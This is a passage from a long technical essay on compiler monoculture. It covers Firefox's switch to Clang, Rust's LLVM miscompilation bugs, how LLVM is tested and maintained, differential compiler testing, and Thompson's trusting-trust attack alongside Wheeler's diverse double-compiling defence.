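GCC's code was about 17 percent smaller in the first case and about a third smaller in the second. He also said GCC's builds were generally faster and that its warnings had led to fixes nobody would otherwise have made. He hoped Rust would eventually be able to use GCC's back end, which would allow inlining between the two languages without Clang.

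Mozilla's own measurements favored Clang. Mike Hommey of Mozilla reported in *Firefox is now built with clang LTO on all platforms* (2018) that most speed tests on Linux improved by more than 5 percent after the switch, and one by 18 percent. But Mozilla was comparing Clang with link-time optimization to GCC 6.4 without it. Hommey had tried link-time optimization with GCC and run into linker errors, and an upgrade to GCC 7 broke compatibility with older Linux systems. Clang was still faster overall when neither build used link-time optimization. Because GCC 6 dated from 2016, the results are better evidence about the compilers available to Mozilla than about GCC's best performance.

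### O'Callahan's distinction

Robert O'Callahan, who had worked on Gecko for many years, gave Froyd a better argument. He wrote that a browser monoculture gives one company too much power over the web, which affects everyone, while a compiler monoculture gives its maker too much power over C++, which affects only software developers. Whoever controls the web can make surveillance easier or favour some kinds of content, but O'Callahan couldn't see how control of C++ would give anyone much power over other things. Kaiser answered that browsers are written in C++.

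#### Who pays

The burden of Mozilla's choice fell mainly on Linux distributions such as Fedora, whose rules required GCC wherever a project still supported it. In December 2018, Martin Stránský, who maintains Fedora's Firefox package, asked for permission to use Clang in a request titled *Firefox is switching from gcc to clang/llvm* (Stránský, 2018). He had found Mozilla's own builds 10 to 20 percent faster than Fedora's, mainly because of optimizations that Fedora wasn't using. Fedora's steering committee granted an exception.

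The committee reversed the decision in January 2019, after Fedora's compiler experts pointed out that Clang lacked some of the protections Fedora applies to its programs. For example, Clang accepted but ignored an option meant to stop an attacker from pushing a program's stack into other memory. The committee preferred the safer build because a browser handles untrusted pages.

Keeping GCC meant dealing with problems that Mozilla's own builds didn't have. In 2020 GCC bugs stopped Stránský from building Firefox for Fedora 33. In December 2025 Fedora's copy of Firefox 146 crashed at startup on 64-bit ARM processors while Mozilla's worked (Red Hat Bugzilla, 2025, *firefox-146.0-2 crashes on startup on aarch64*). Stránský suspected the difference in compilers was a factor. A month later, Firefox also crashed when compiled with the tools for Fedora's next release, and a GCC update fixed this in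 March (Williamson, 2026, *Firefox builds with current Rawhide toolchain crash on startup*).

These cases mostly support O'Callahan. Packagers did the extra work, and in December 2025 Fedora's automated tests held back the broken package. But a security update can reach ordinary users late because a packager is waiting for a compiler fix.

Fedora relaxed its rule in 2021. Under Fedora's *CompilerPolicy Change* (2021), packagers may choose either compiler if they have a good technical reason.

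#### Switching back

At the end of 2018 Mozilla could still have returned to GCC without much trouble. *Even more fun with building and benchmarking Firefox with GCC and Clang* (Hubička, 2018) describes how Hubička used Mozilla's test servers to rebuild Firefox with GCC 8. He had a working copy in three days and had solved most of its speed problems four days later. The GCC version's main library was 82 MB, compared with 111 MB for Clang's. Of 40 speed tests, 20 showed a difference too large to be noise, and GCC was faster in 15 of those.

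A commenter on Froyd's post argued that adapting a browser to another compiler is easy compared with writing another browser. An expert on GCC took a week to adapt Firefox to that compiler, while Ladybird's developers took more than seven years to bring a new browser engine to its first alpha.

Hubička's result, though, depended on replacing five files with versions that Clang had already compiled. They belonged to Skia, Google's drawing library, whose fastest routines use extensions to C++ that GCC doesn't support. In Hubička's first GCC build, one drawing test ran 75 percent slower than in Mozilla's build. Removing two restrictions on compilers other than Clang cut the gap to 39 percent, and the missing routines accounted for the rest. A few weeks earlier, Google had deleted Skia's alternative routines for GCC and MSVC, leaving those compilers with slow, general-purpose code.

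This is a small example of the leverage that O'Callahan couldn't see. Google chose Clang for its own reasons, but its choice made GCC less attractive to Mozilla, which also uses Skia.

The gap seems to have widened since then. The Gentoo Wiki's *Firefox Benchmarks 2025 Q1* (2025), a hobbyist's comparison on one computer, gave Clang a higher total score than GCC in every configuration. GCC tied on responsiveness when both compilers used all their optimizations, and it still produced smaller programs. The tester guessed that Clang led partly because Mozilla's developers test mainly with it. If so, a similar process leaves websites working best in Chrome.

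#### What users can choose

A site that works only in Chrome forces its visitors to use Chrome, with its settings, extensions and privacy rules. Firefox users rarely know which compiler Mozilla used, and the choice doesn't affect which sites they can open. Developers can also install several compilers on one machine and use whichever one each project needs. O'Callahan's distinction holds up well on this test.

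Relying on one compiler also exposes Firefox to shared bugs, whoever controls the compiler. Before Firefox moved to Clang on every platform, a miscompilation in MSVC could damage it on Windows but not on Linux. A similar mistake in Clang could now affect Firefox on all of them. Apple also builds WebKit with Clang, so switching among the three main engines usually doesn't mean switching compilers. The engines share Clang much as they shared libwebp in 2023, although a compiler bug that attackers can exploit in a finished browser is probably much rarer than a flaw in the browser's own code.

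### Which compilers Firefox and Chromium support

Mozilla dropped MSVC with Firefox 63 in October 2018. Firefox 64 was the first version that Mozilla compiled with Clang on all its main platforms. The last stage of the move took about three months and 77 bug reports assigned to Hommey alone. Froyd had expected GCC support to fade soon afterwards, but it remains:

| Compiler | Firefox | Chromium |
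|---|---|---|
| Clang | Supported on every main platform | The only supported compiler |
| GCC | Fully supported on Linux for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors | Volunteers' patches accepted, without automatic tests |
| MSVC | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Mozilla promises in *Supported Build Hosts and Targets* to reverse any change that breaks Firefox on a fully supported platform, but the promise has limits. In early 2026 a user called bojan found that Firefox 148 wouldn't compile with GCC 15.2.1 on Fedora. Several files lacked a line that loads a standard set of definitions, and Mozilla added it in Firefox 149. Mozilla's regular builds with the minimum supported compilers would probably have missed the problem, because Firefox's minimum GCC version has been 10 since August 2025 (Hommey, 2025, *Minimum supported versions of GCC and Clang changed*). Even a GCC build now needs part of Clang,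 which Firefox's build process uses to read C++ definitions for its Rust code.

Chromium's developers have gone further. Chromium's *Configurations supported by the toolchain team* puts safety, speed and ease of maintenance ahead of following the C++ standard for its own sake. Chromium's code uses Clang's language extensions and relies on guarantees that libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library, provides beyond the standard. For example, libc++ reliably crashes the program after certain programming errors, where the standard would allow it to continue with corrupted data.

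Anyone who compiles Chromium with other tools may therefore get a browser that runs but has security holes. Chromium now needs things that the written standard does not describe, and the W3C wanted to avoid this kind of dependence with SQLite. Since version 138, even volunteers who use GCC have had to use libc++ with it. Dapena (2023), who kept Chromium working with GCC for Linux devices, still advised people to move to Clang.

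WebKit's developers compromised between Apple, which wants new C++ features early, and Linux distributions, which want to use the compilers they already have. WebKit supports some of the compilers in current Ubuntu and Debian releases until a year after the next release, but its developers don't promise that GCC will be among them.

Mozilla's arrangement on Linux is close to what David Baron, a Gecko developer, recommended ten years before the switch. In 2008 a group of Mozilla machines called Tinderbox repeatedly fetched the newest code and reported whether it compiled. Mozilla had begun to make these machines identical to make them easier to maintain.

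Baron (2008), in *The costs of monoculture*, accepted that Mozilla should compile its releases in one controlled setup, since changing the compiler can change whose computers Firefox runs on. But he argued that the testing machines should vary as much as the computers of the people who build and use Firefox, because problems that appear with a different compiler or system would go unnoticed on identical machines. Baron feared that Mozilla would gradually come to depend on one setup, and would then lose contributors and be unable to adopt new compilers. He compared this to companies that required Windows XP and Internet Explorer 7 on every computer because it made their internal websites easier to write.

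On Linux, Mozilla builds its Firefox releases with Clang and still tests that GCC can compile the browser. On Windows, macOS and Android, Mozilla fully supports only Clang.

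## LLVM: one back end under many languages

Mozilla could inline C++ functions into Rust code because Clang and the Rust compiler both produce LLVM's intermediate representation. Chris Lattner and Vikram Adve started LLVM at the University of Illinois in 2000. Most compilers then were single large programs, and nobody could easily reuse one part, such as the optimizer, elsewhere. Lattner explains in *LLVM* that the project set out to build a compiler as a set of reusable libraries instead.

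### Why new languages use it

For M languages and N types of processor, separate compilers need M×N translators, while a shared representation needs M front ends and N back ends, or M+N parts. With only one language or one processor, sharing needs one more part than separate compilers do, but the saving grows as more languages and processors are added. In the first section's example of ten languages and five processors, the inventor of an eleventh language writes one front end instead of five translators, and a company with a new processor writes one back end instead of ten translators.

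Language designers could already share a compiler in three ways, but Lattner found them limiting. They could target the virtual machines built for Java or .NET, but their language then had to accept automatic memory management and a particular way of representing objects, which suits a language like C badly. They could translate their language into C and use a C compiler, but this slowed compilation and made the result hard to debug. They could also write a front end for GCC, which supported several languages and many processors, but GCC's parts depended heavily on one another. Its back end read the front end's data structures to produce debugging information, so a newcomer had to learn a good deal about both.

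In LLVM, the intermediate representation is the only connection between the front end and the optimizer. It has a readable text form as well as a compact binary one, so a beginner's front end can print text and pass it to the optimizer. According to LLVM's list of features, someone who knew nothing about the system wrote a front end in four days.

The optimizer is a series of passes, each of which reads the representation, changes it and hands it to the next. In version 2.8, Clang ran 67 passes at its highest optimization setting and none at its lowest. A developer who wants a fast compiler for image processing can choose and reorder the passes that matter, add new ones and leave unused ones out of the finished compiler.

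LLVM's licence also suited companies. Wikipedia describes the original University of Illinois licence as permissive, and the Apache 2.0 licence that replaced it is too. A company can sell a product containing a modified LLVM without publishing its changes, whereas anyone who distributes a modified GCC must publish theirs. Apple hired Lattner in 2005 and formed a team to develop LLVM for its own tools.

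Small language projects gain the most from LLVM. In *How bad is LLVM really*, the developer of C3, a minor language, responded to complaints that LLVM is bad and slow by arguing that it gives newcomers production-quality code on many platforms. One person could not write an optimizer and a dozen back ends of similar quality.

### The compilers that depend on it

These are some of the production compilers that use LLVM, most of them from LLVM's own list of users:

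| Compiler | What it compiles |
|---|---|
| Clang | C, C++ and Objective-C |
| The Rust compiler | Rust |
| Apple's Swift compiler | Swift, the language of most modern iPhone apps |
| Julia | Julia, a language for scientific computing |
| LDC | D, a relative of C++ |
| Falcon, from Azul Systems | Java |
| BiSheng, from Huawei | C, C++ and Fortran for Huawei's servers |
| Sony's compiler | Programs for the PlayStation 4 and 5 |
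| NVIDIA's CUDA compiler | Programs for NVIDIA's graphics processors |
| XLA | Machine-learning calculations |

The University of Illinois' *The LLVM Compiler Infrastructure* (2025) also lists many Android devices and Google services among LLVM's users, and reports that virtually all software on Apple's devices is built with LLVM. The project's list includes past users too, such as Unladen Swallow, a long-defunct attempt at a faster Python.

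Some languages also depend on LLVM more than others. C and C++ programmers can use GCC, which Linux distributions still rely on heavily. Swift and Julia programmers have no comparable alternative, and Rust's other back ends are not yet a full replacement. By the definition in the first section, LLVM is a monoculture for those three languages but not for C, where GCC is the other main choice.

### Where a defect travels

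The M+N design also determines how far a bug can spread. Ten languages and five processors make fifty combinations. A bug in one front end can affect five of them, a bug in one back end can affect ten, and a bug in the optimizer can affect all fifty.

An LLVM bug does harm only when a program contains the pattern that triggers it, and front ends for different languages produce different patterns. A flaw can therefore go unnoticed for years among C programs and then break many programs in another language, as Rust's developers have found more than once.

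### Rust's promise about pointers

A mutable reference in Rust, written `&mut`, lets a function change a value stored somewhere else. Rust's rules guarantee that nothing else reads or changes that value while the reference is in use, so two mutable references given to the same function never point to the same place. The discussion in *mutable noalias* on GitHub includes a short example of what a compiler can do with this guarantee:

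```rust
fn foo(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    *x = 23;
    *y = 19;
    *x
}
```

The function stores 23 through `x`, stores 19 through `y` and returns the value at `x`. In ordinary C, `x` and `y` might point to the same place, and the function would then return 19, so the compiled code has to read the value again. In Rust they can't, so the compiled code can return 23 without rereading it.

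The Rust compiler passes the guarantee to LLVM by marking such a pointer "noalias", meaning that no other pointer leads to the same memory. C has a similar keyword, `restrict`, but programmers seldom use it because they must add it by hand and are responsible if the guarantee is false. Rust's compiler could add the mark to nearly every mutable reference in every program. According to an answer to the Stack Overflow question *why does the rust compiler not optimize code*, this triggered unusual cases in LLVM more than it could handle correctly.

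The first fault involved panics. When a Rust program hits an error it can't handle, it normally unwinds, exiting each function in turn and cleaning up as it goes. Some of LLVM's passes handled "noalias" wrongly on these exit paths. Rust's developers found that the fault affected only mutable references and that removing the mark slowed programs only slightly, so they removed it.

They restored it in 2018, and a different fault appeared. A Rust library for matrix arithmetic was swapping rows incorrectly. In *Enable noalias annotations* on GitHub, the programmer Nikita Popov and another contributor separately traced the problem and posted nearly identical explanations at about the same time, with small C programs as proof.

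One of those C programs starts with the numbers 10 and 20 and runs a loop three times. On each pass it copies one number over the other and then replaces the original with 7:

| Pass | Copy | Replace with 7 | Numbers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First over second | First | 7, 10 |
| 2 | Second over first | Second | 10, 7 |
| 3 | First over second | First | 7, 10 |

A small function does the copying, and the `restrict` keyword on its two pointers promises that they don't refer to the same memory. That promise is true on any one pass, because the source and the destination are different numbers. LLVM inlined the function into the loop and labelled the two memory accesses as never overlapping. It then unrolled the loop, writing out the three passes in sequence to avoid the overhead of looping, and copied the labels unchanged.

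The labels had described a single pass, but they now covered all three, implying that no source on any pass overlapped a destination on any other. This was false, because the first number is a source on passes 1 and 3 and a destination on pass 2. Pass 1 set that number to 7, and pass 2 changed it to 10. The labels implied that the write on pass 2 couldn't have changed it, so on pass 3 the optimizer could reuse the 7 instead of reading the 10. The program then ends with 7 and 7 instead of 7 and 10.

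Unrolling should have given each iteration new labels. The contributors searched LLVM's history and found that a change in June 2017 had exposed the fault, which was probably older. They also found that GCC miscompiled the same C program, producing a different wrong answer. An independent compiler would not have protected a C programmer who used `restrict` this way, although comparing the two compilers' outputs would have revealed an error.

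Rust 1.29.2 turned the optimization off on 12 October 2018, before the team had found the root cause (Rust Blog, *Announcing Rust 1.29.2*, 2018). A reviewer had approved a patch for LLVM, but nobody had merged it, and the reviewer no longer reviewed patches. A different fix eventually went into LLVM 12, and Rust's developers turned the optimization back on for that version in March 2021 (GitHub, *Enable mutable noalias for LLVM >= 12*).

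The next one soon turned up. A list of bug reports on depscope.dev includes another miscompilation from the "mutable noalias" logic, and the developers kept the optimization out of Rust 1.53. It returned in Rust 1.54 on 29 July 2021. The programmer yohhoy, in *Rustのmutable参照はLLVMのnoalias*, reproduces a list of the versions affected, which the 2018 announcement helps to refine:

| Rust versions | Released | Mark on mutable references |
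|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.7 | May 2015 to March 2016 | On |
| 1.8 to 1.27 | April 2016 to mid-2018 | Off |
| 1.28 to 1.29.1 | August to September 2018 | On |
| 1.29.2 to 1.53 | October 2018 to June 2021 | Off |
| 1.54 onwards | From July 2021 | On, with LLVM 12 or later |

When Rust's developers first removed the mark, benchmarks ran 0 to 5 percent slower, although some tight loops may have lost more. Turning it back on slowed compilation because LLVM had more optimizing to do. In one test with Servo's code for applying CSS, LLVM's part of compilation took 28.5 percent longer. Developers of Fuchsia, a Google operating system, later found that 46 of their speed tests improved and 18 got worse, and reported that no new miscompilations had appeared since March 2021.

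Some of the difficulty came from Rust itself. Some Rust data structures contain pointers to themselves, and it was unclear whether Rust's guarantee held for them. The compiler therefore leaves the mark off many such structures, and the maintainers of at least one library changed their code to make sure the compiler would do so. Rust had no complete written rules about pointers, so nobody could say in every case whether LLVM or the Rust program was at fault.

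### Loops that never end

The C++ standard lets a compiler assume that every thread eventually does something observable, such as stopping or writing output. A compiler may therefore delete a loop that has no effect, without proving that the loop ends. Rust has no such rule, and C makes an exception for the simplest deliberate infinite loops. LLVM nevertheless applied the C++ assumption to code from every language.

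Consider this Rust function, which is pointless but valid:

```rust
fn read(list: &[i32], i: usize) -> i32 {
    while i >= list.len() {}
    list[i]
}
```

If `i` is too large for the list, the function should loop forever. Rust normally also checks `i` before reading `list[i]`, and stops the program if `i` is out of range. An optimizer can remove this check because the loop ends only when `i` is in range. It can then remove the loop too, because the loop has no effect and the optimizer assumes it must end eventually. If `i` is too large, the function now reads whatever lies in memory beyond the end of the list.

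Ralf Jung, who researches Rust's memory rules, reported the problem on 29 September 2015. His report, *LLVM loop optimization can make safe programs crash* (Jung 2015), included a program that crashed although it used none of Rust's unsafe features, which are the only ones supposed to allow such errors. Within two months, another developer had shown that the bug could defeat the bounds checks on arrays. A third had already compared the possible consequences to Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL library that let strangers read servers' memory.

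Programmers hit the bug by accident. One was following the official Rust book's exercise on building a web server and temporarily left a loop empty, and the program crashed with an illegal instruction. Another typed `filter` instead of `take_while` and produced an endless calculation, which the compiler reduced to a single instruction that crashes the program.

The same C++ assumption in LLVM caused this defect in Julia too, though the result was milder. In *Simple infinite loops not looping*, a thread on the language's forum, a user found that a function returned at once when its loop should have run forever. Another user reported that the loop ran forever in Julia 0.4 and 0.5 but not in 0.6.

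Rust's developers could have worked around the bug by inserting a marker in every loop to tell LLVM that something observable was happening. Rousskov (2020), writing for the compiler team in *Resolving Rust's forward progress guarantees*, reported that this made compilation 3 to 30 percent slower. The team was inserting far more markers than necessary, but the Rust compiler would have had to analyse loops as well as LLVM did to insert them only where needed. By January 2021 a narrower workaround had caused no noticeable slowdown but still missed some loops.

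LLVM's developers solved the problem by reversing the default. LLVM now applies the C++ rule only to code that a front end has marked with an attribute called "mustprogress". Popov (2021) closed LLVM's own report of the bug, *Infinite loops are optimized out in languages without forward progress guarantees*, on 24 January 2021, noting that some wrong assumptions might remain. Rust's report closed on 5 March, when Rust adopted LLVM 12, nearly five and a half years after Jung opened the report.

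A Rust user, daira, complained that the team seemed willing to leave serious bugs unfixed whenever the obvious repair might slow programs down or break existing code. Daira thought the marker would have been an adequate stopgap from the start. Jung thought it was not that simple. Measurements from 2020 support Jung on the slowdown caused by the crude version, but the later workaround, which caused less slowdown, suggests that the team could have protected many programs sooner.

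Fixing the default did not remove every such bug. LLVM's *[IndVar] Miscompile due to removal of an infinite loop* (2026), filed on 28 February 2026, reports one in a pass that simplifies loop counters.

### Many contributors, few reviewers

Popov later became LLVM's lead maintainer, and in January 2026 he published an account of the project's weaknesses. LLVM has millions of lines of C++, and its developers make well over a hundred changes on a normal working day. Many people write code for it, but too few review it. The project has good tests for individual passes but weak end-to-end tests, which would check that a program compiled from source code produces the correct result. Its developers also know of miscompilations they have not fixed.

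Some of these problems follow from who pays for the work. Kleckner (2026), in *Testing Funnel*, a keynote at an LLVM conference, noted that six of the ten organisations that contribute most to LLVM sell computing hardware or designs for it. These companies have a reason to pay for code that makes their own processors fast, and less reason to pay for reviews of a competitor's changes. The unmerged "noalias" patch is a small example of what can happen when nobody has the job of finishing a review.

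Many companies, including NVIDIA, keep their own copies of LLVM and run private tests on them. Developers who change the shared code cannot run these tests beforehand. When a change makes one fail, the company can ask for a fix, alter its own code, or patch its copy and maintain the patch indefinitely.

In one of Kleckner's examples, someone reported a problem 12 days after the change went in. Nine people wrote 34 comments totalling 6,464 words, which would take about two hours just to type. In another, the report came after five days, and three people wrote nearly 6,000 words. Kleckner did not blame the developers who made the changes, because nobody can meet a requirement that exists only in someone else's private tests. When a program has enough users, someone will depend on each detail of how it behaves, whatever its documentation promises. The same thing happened with SQLite's quirks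 in Web SQL.

LLVM's automatic tests have improved. *New & Improved LLVM Premerge Testing* (Tice and Grossman, 2025) describes the system that checked proposed changes from 2019 to May 2025 as slow, flaky and badly maintained. The replacement has engineers on call and gives a result in about 30 minutes, which is too short for heavy testing. The Rust compiler's developers can test more, but a change can wait five to ten hours in the queue, which slows everyone down.

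Kleckner argued that LLVM lacks a stage between quick checks and a company's final testing, where the project would compile real programs and run them. Linux distributions give GCC some of this testing by building thousands of packages with it. Kleckner proposed a similar service for Clang and shared tools that would trace a failure to the change that caused it. Developers could build these tools once and use them for Clang, Swift, Rust and the compilers for graphics processors.

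For now, the separate languages do part of this testing themselves. Rust publishes an experimental build every night, and in August 2025 one began to give wrong results because of an LLVM miscompilation. Rust's developers rated the bug critical, according to *Miscomputation error on nightly starting with 2025-08-11* on GitHub, and LLVM's developers fixed it.

On 16 July 2026 the Rust team released version 1.97.1 solely to fix another LLVM bug, a miscompilation in an optimization. A change in Rust 1.97.0 had made the bug more likely to appear, so the team undid that change and added LLVM's fix. *Announcing Rust 1.97.1* (Rust Blog, 2026) also reports that the bug had been present since at least Rust 1.87, released in May 2025. For 14 months, LLVM's tests, Rust's tests and users' programs had not exposed it clearly enough for anyone to fix it.

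Sharing still helps more often than these cases suggest. LLVM has thousands of contributors, and they fix most miscompilations soon after somebody reports them. Rust's developers needed the "noalias" repair most, but it also corrected C programs that use `restrict`. Julia's users got a fix for infinite loops largely because Rust's users had complained for years. If each language had its own optimizer, Rust's developers would have had to find and fix every optimizer bug themselves, with far fewer people.

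A fix to LLVM does not reach every language at once. Rust keeps its own copy of LLVM, and its developers sometimes copy individual fixes into it before a full upgrade. Each upgrade takes work. Moving to LLVM 12, for example, took a while because new bugs at first stopped the Rust compiler from building itself.

### Writing down what the shared code means

Rust's two long-running bugs both arose because the exact meaning of LLVM's representation, which was supposed to be language-independent, depended partly on what C and C++ compilers happened to need. Lattner listed well-defined semantics among the representation's design goals, and the project has been filling gaps in the definition ever since.

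One gap concerns memory that a program has not yet set. LLVM has long represented its contents with a special value called "undef", which may take a different value each time the program uses it. For an ordinary whole number x, 2×x equals x+x. If x is undef, the two uses in x+x can differ, say 1 and 2, so the sum can be 3, whereas 2×x is always even. An optimizer that replaces 2×x with x+x therefore allows a result that the original program could never produce.

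*Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) showed that two additions to LLVM's intermediate representation would let it drop its remaining uses of undef. The change had minimal effect on compile time and on the speed of the compiled programs.

A second gap concerns copies of raw memory. Suppose one array ends where another begins. A pointer to the end of the first array and a pointer to the start of the second hold the same address, but a program may change the second array only through the second pointer. Compiler writers use the term provenance for the information about which memory a pointer may reach. C programs often copy pointers one byte at a time, and Clang translates those bytes into ordinary integers, which have no provenance. The optimizer may then swap one pointer for the other because their addresses are equal, and discard a write that the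 program needed.

LLVM's *GSoC 2025* (2025) describes a project to fix this with a new "byte" type, which can hold either a number or part of a pointer, and cites bug 37469, a known miscompilation caused by the present design. The proposal *[RFC] Add a New Byte Type to LLVM IR* puts the average slowdown at about 0.2 percent, down from about 0.8 percent in a stricter version. Small slowdowns like these help explain why known miscompilations can survive, since the fix affects every user while few programs ever run into the bug.

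*Add initial support for the byte type* (Jung, 2026) shows that developers, including Jung, were reviewing the code and documentation for the new type in February 2026. Experience with Rust is thus helping to shape rules that will also apply to C++ and Swift. A working group is revising the definition of the whole representation, starting with provenance. It plans to write the rules in plain English in LLVM's reference manual and to update the optimizer, the front ends and Alive2, a tool that checks optimizations mathematically, to match.

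The revision will make it easier to decide who is at fault when something breaks. It would also help anyone writing a second optimizer for the same representation, since they could follow the manual instead of copying what LLVM does.

### Has a compiler flaw caused an attack like those on browsers?

The infinite-loop bug is the closest case in LLVM's history to the browser flaws of 2023. It affected several languages at once, lasted for years, and in Rust could remove the checks that stop attackers from reading or overwriting memory. Its recorded harm, though, was crashes that puzzled programmers, and nobody who discussed the bug over those five years described an attack that used it.

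Some LLVM bugs are also listed in the public catalogue of security flaws. Versions before 18.1.3 could generate ARM code that overwrote a return address without saving it first (CVE-2024-31852). LLVM's developers thought an attack unlikely because a function with this fault would crash on most normal inputs, so its programmers would probably notice before releasing it.

An attacker who knows about a miscompilation still has to find a useful program that contains it. If a bug damages one program in a hundred, about ten of a thousand popular programs will have the flaw, each in a different place, and most will need a separate attack. The libwebp flaw, by contrast, was in every program that used the library to open WebP images, so attackers could aim similar images at many products. Developers also use different versions of LLVM with different settings, which adds some variety even among programs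 in the same language.

The repair, however, is harder than it was for libwebp. On Linux, one new copy of libwebp fixed every program that shared it, but a corrected compiler doesn't change programs that already exist. Their developers have to adopt the new version, recompile everything and send the result to users, and they may not know which of their programs need it. Rust's 1.97.1 announcement doesn't describe the code that triggered the bug, so a cautious developer would have to rebuild every program compiled since version 1.87.

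## A second compiler as a check on the first

One of the small C programs that Rust's developers tried gave one wrong answer when compiled with LLVM and another when compiled with GCC. The difference alone was evidence of a bug. Testers deliberately look for such differences, which is called differential testing.

### Comparing compilers' answers

A tester compiles one program with several compilers, runs each compiled version and compares the outputs. If the program has only one correct meaning, every output should be the same. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, so a computer can generate and run millions of test programs. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which one is wrong, and a person then checks.

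*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool developed at the University of Utah that generates random C programs for comparing compilers. The comparison is difficult because C leaves many results open. If a program adds 1 to the largest number a signed integer can hold, the standard allows anything to happen, so two correct compilers may produce different results. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behavior like this, and 52 more cases in which the compiler may choose among several options. Csmith analyzes each program while generating it and discards any piece whose result could depend on these behaviors. It also wraps risky arithmetic in small functions that check for overflow first. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from its global variables, so an error in almost any part of the program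 changes the output.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which can hold up a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. CompCert, whose developers have proved its optimizations correct with a computer's help, was the most reliable. Csmith found errors in unproved parts of CompCert, but none in its optimizer.

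Differential testing can't detect a bug that makes every compiler give the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this, but they had never seen even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They had many chances to see it, since LLVM 2.4 miscompiled about 7.5 percent of the million random programs in one run, though a few common bugs probably caused most of those failures. Experiments on separately written programs, by contrast, had found many shared errors.

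They suspected that unrelated compilers disagree because their intermediate representations differ and most compiler bugs are in the passes that work on them. If so, comparing Clang with GCC is a much stronger test than comparing it with another LLVM-based compiler, which shares its optimizer.

Newer tools use AI to write test programs that look more like real code. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects as small, self-contained C functions, which produced 553,246 usable functions for $394. Compiling the functions one at a time exposed no bugs. Their tool, LegoFuzz, then joined them into programs of up to tens of thousands of lines, compiled these with GCC and Clang at five optimization levels each, and compared the results.

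LegoFuzz found 66 bugs, 23 in GCC and 43 in LLVM, and developers had fixed 56 of them by the time Ni and Li published. Thirty were miscompilations, 16 in GCC and 14 in LLVM. One of the GCC miscompilations came from code that dated from at least 2006, so Csmith's years of testing had missed it. Many bugs evidently remain to be found. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 from a 72-hour campaign, 60 in GCC and 62 in LLVM, most of them in the front ends.

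A tester with only one compiler can compare its optimization levels. *GapForge* (2026) describes a test of this kind that found 12 failures in GCC and LLVM, four of them miscompilations. In tests of RISC-V compilers, *RVISmith* (2025) reports that comparisons between compilers and between optimization levels could catch all the new bugs. Comparing equivalent programs under one compiler at one setting caught only four, all of them crashes.

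Comparing one compiler's optimization levels can still miss a bug that appears at all of them. Csmith exposed such a bug in the copy of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, where a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 returned true at every level. A second compiler would have produced the right result, and so would the standard version of GCC, which lacked the changes in Ubuntu's copy.

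### Thompson's hidden alteration

Random tests are good at finding mistakes, but are very unlikely to find a deliberate alteration to a compiler that affects only one or two particular programs. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how such an alteration could also disappear from the compiler's source code.

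The C compiler is written in C, so developers use the existing binary, the machine-code file that runs, to compile the next version. Information can pass from one binary to the next without appearing in the source. Thompson gave a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, the symbol for a vertical tab, to the compiler. Its character code is 11, and the first version of the source has to include that number. Once the programmer has compiled and installed that version, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, because the installed binary already translates it to 11. Each new binary will do the same, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

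Thompson used the same trick for an attack. He added code to the compiler that recognized the Unix login program and made it accept a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second piece of code that recognized the compiler itself and inserted both additions. He compiled this source once, installed the binary and deleted the additions. The source was clean, but whenever anyone compiled it with the installed binary, the new binary contained both additions.

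Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they didn't write entirely themselves, however carefully they read the source. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the danger ten years earlier, in a security review of the Multics operating system.

Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. They noticed the growth and experimented until the hidden code stopped reproducing itself. Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what had happened.

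In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to install a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to the apps they built. The security company FireEye estimated that the code was in more than 4,000 apps. The attack was simpler than Thompson's, since developers could remove the code by installing the real Xcode and rebuilding their apps.

### Diverse double-compiling

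In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested in a short online post that a second compiler could expose Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the method in detail, proved it in formal logic and named it.

Suppose developers built the official binary of compiler A by compiling A's source with A itself. To check that binary, a suspicious investigator needs a second compiler, T, that can also compile A's source.

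| Step | Program the investigator runs | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | A's source | Stage 1, a working copy of A |
| 2 | Stage 1 | A's source | Stage 2, another copy of A |
| 3 | A file comparison tool | Stage 2 and A's official binary | A match or a mismatch |

T and A choose different instructions, so stage 1 will differ from the official binary. But both binaries are translations of A's source, so they should behave the same way, just as a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 should print 4 whichever C compiler translates it. A compiler's output is a file, so stage 1 and a clean official binary should produce identical files when they compile A's source.

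If the official binary contains Thompson's alteration, stage 1 and stage 2 are still clean, because T doesn't insert the alteration when compiling A's clean source. Stage 2 therefore doesn't match the official binary. Recompiling A with itself would not reveal the alteration, because the altered compiler would reproduce itself exactly. The usual compiler self-test, which GCC also uses, has the same weakness. If the developers built A with an older version rather than with itself, the investigator uses T to compile the older version's source in step 1.

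For the method to work, T must accept the source it compiles in step 1, including any nonstandard language features, and interpret them as A's developers intended. A must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same file from the same input. The investigator must also know exactly how the developers built the official binary. Wheeler found that organizations often hadn't kept enough information to rebuild their own compilers.

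The investigator must also be able to trust T, the computers and the comparison tool, at least for this job. T can be slow, produce slow programs or run on a different type of processor. It could even contain a malicious alteration, as long as that doesn't affect the test. A simple compiler, or a formally verified one like CompCert, is therefore a good choice for T even if nobody would use it to build finished software.

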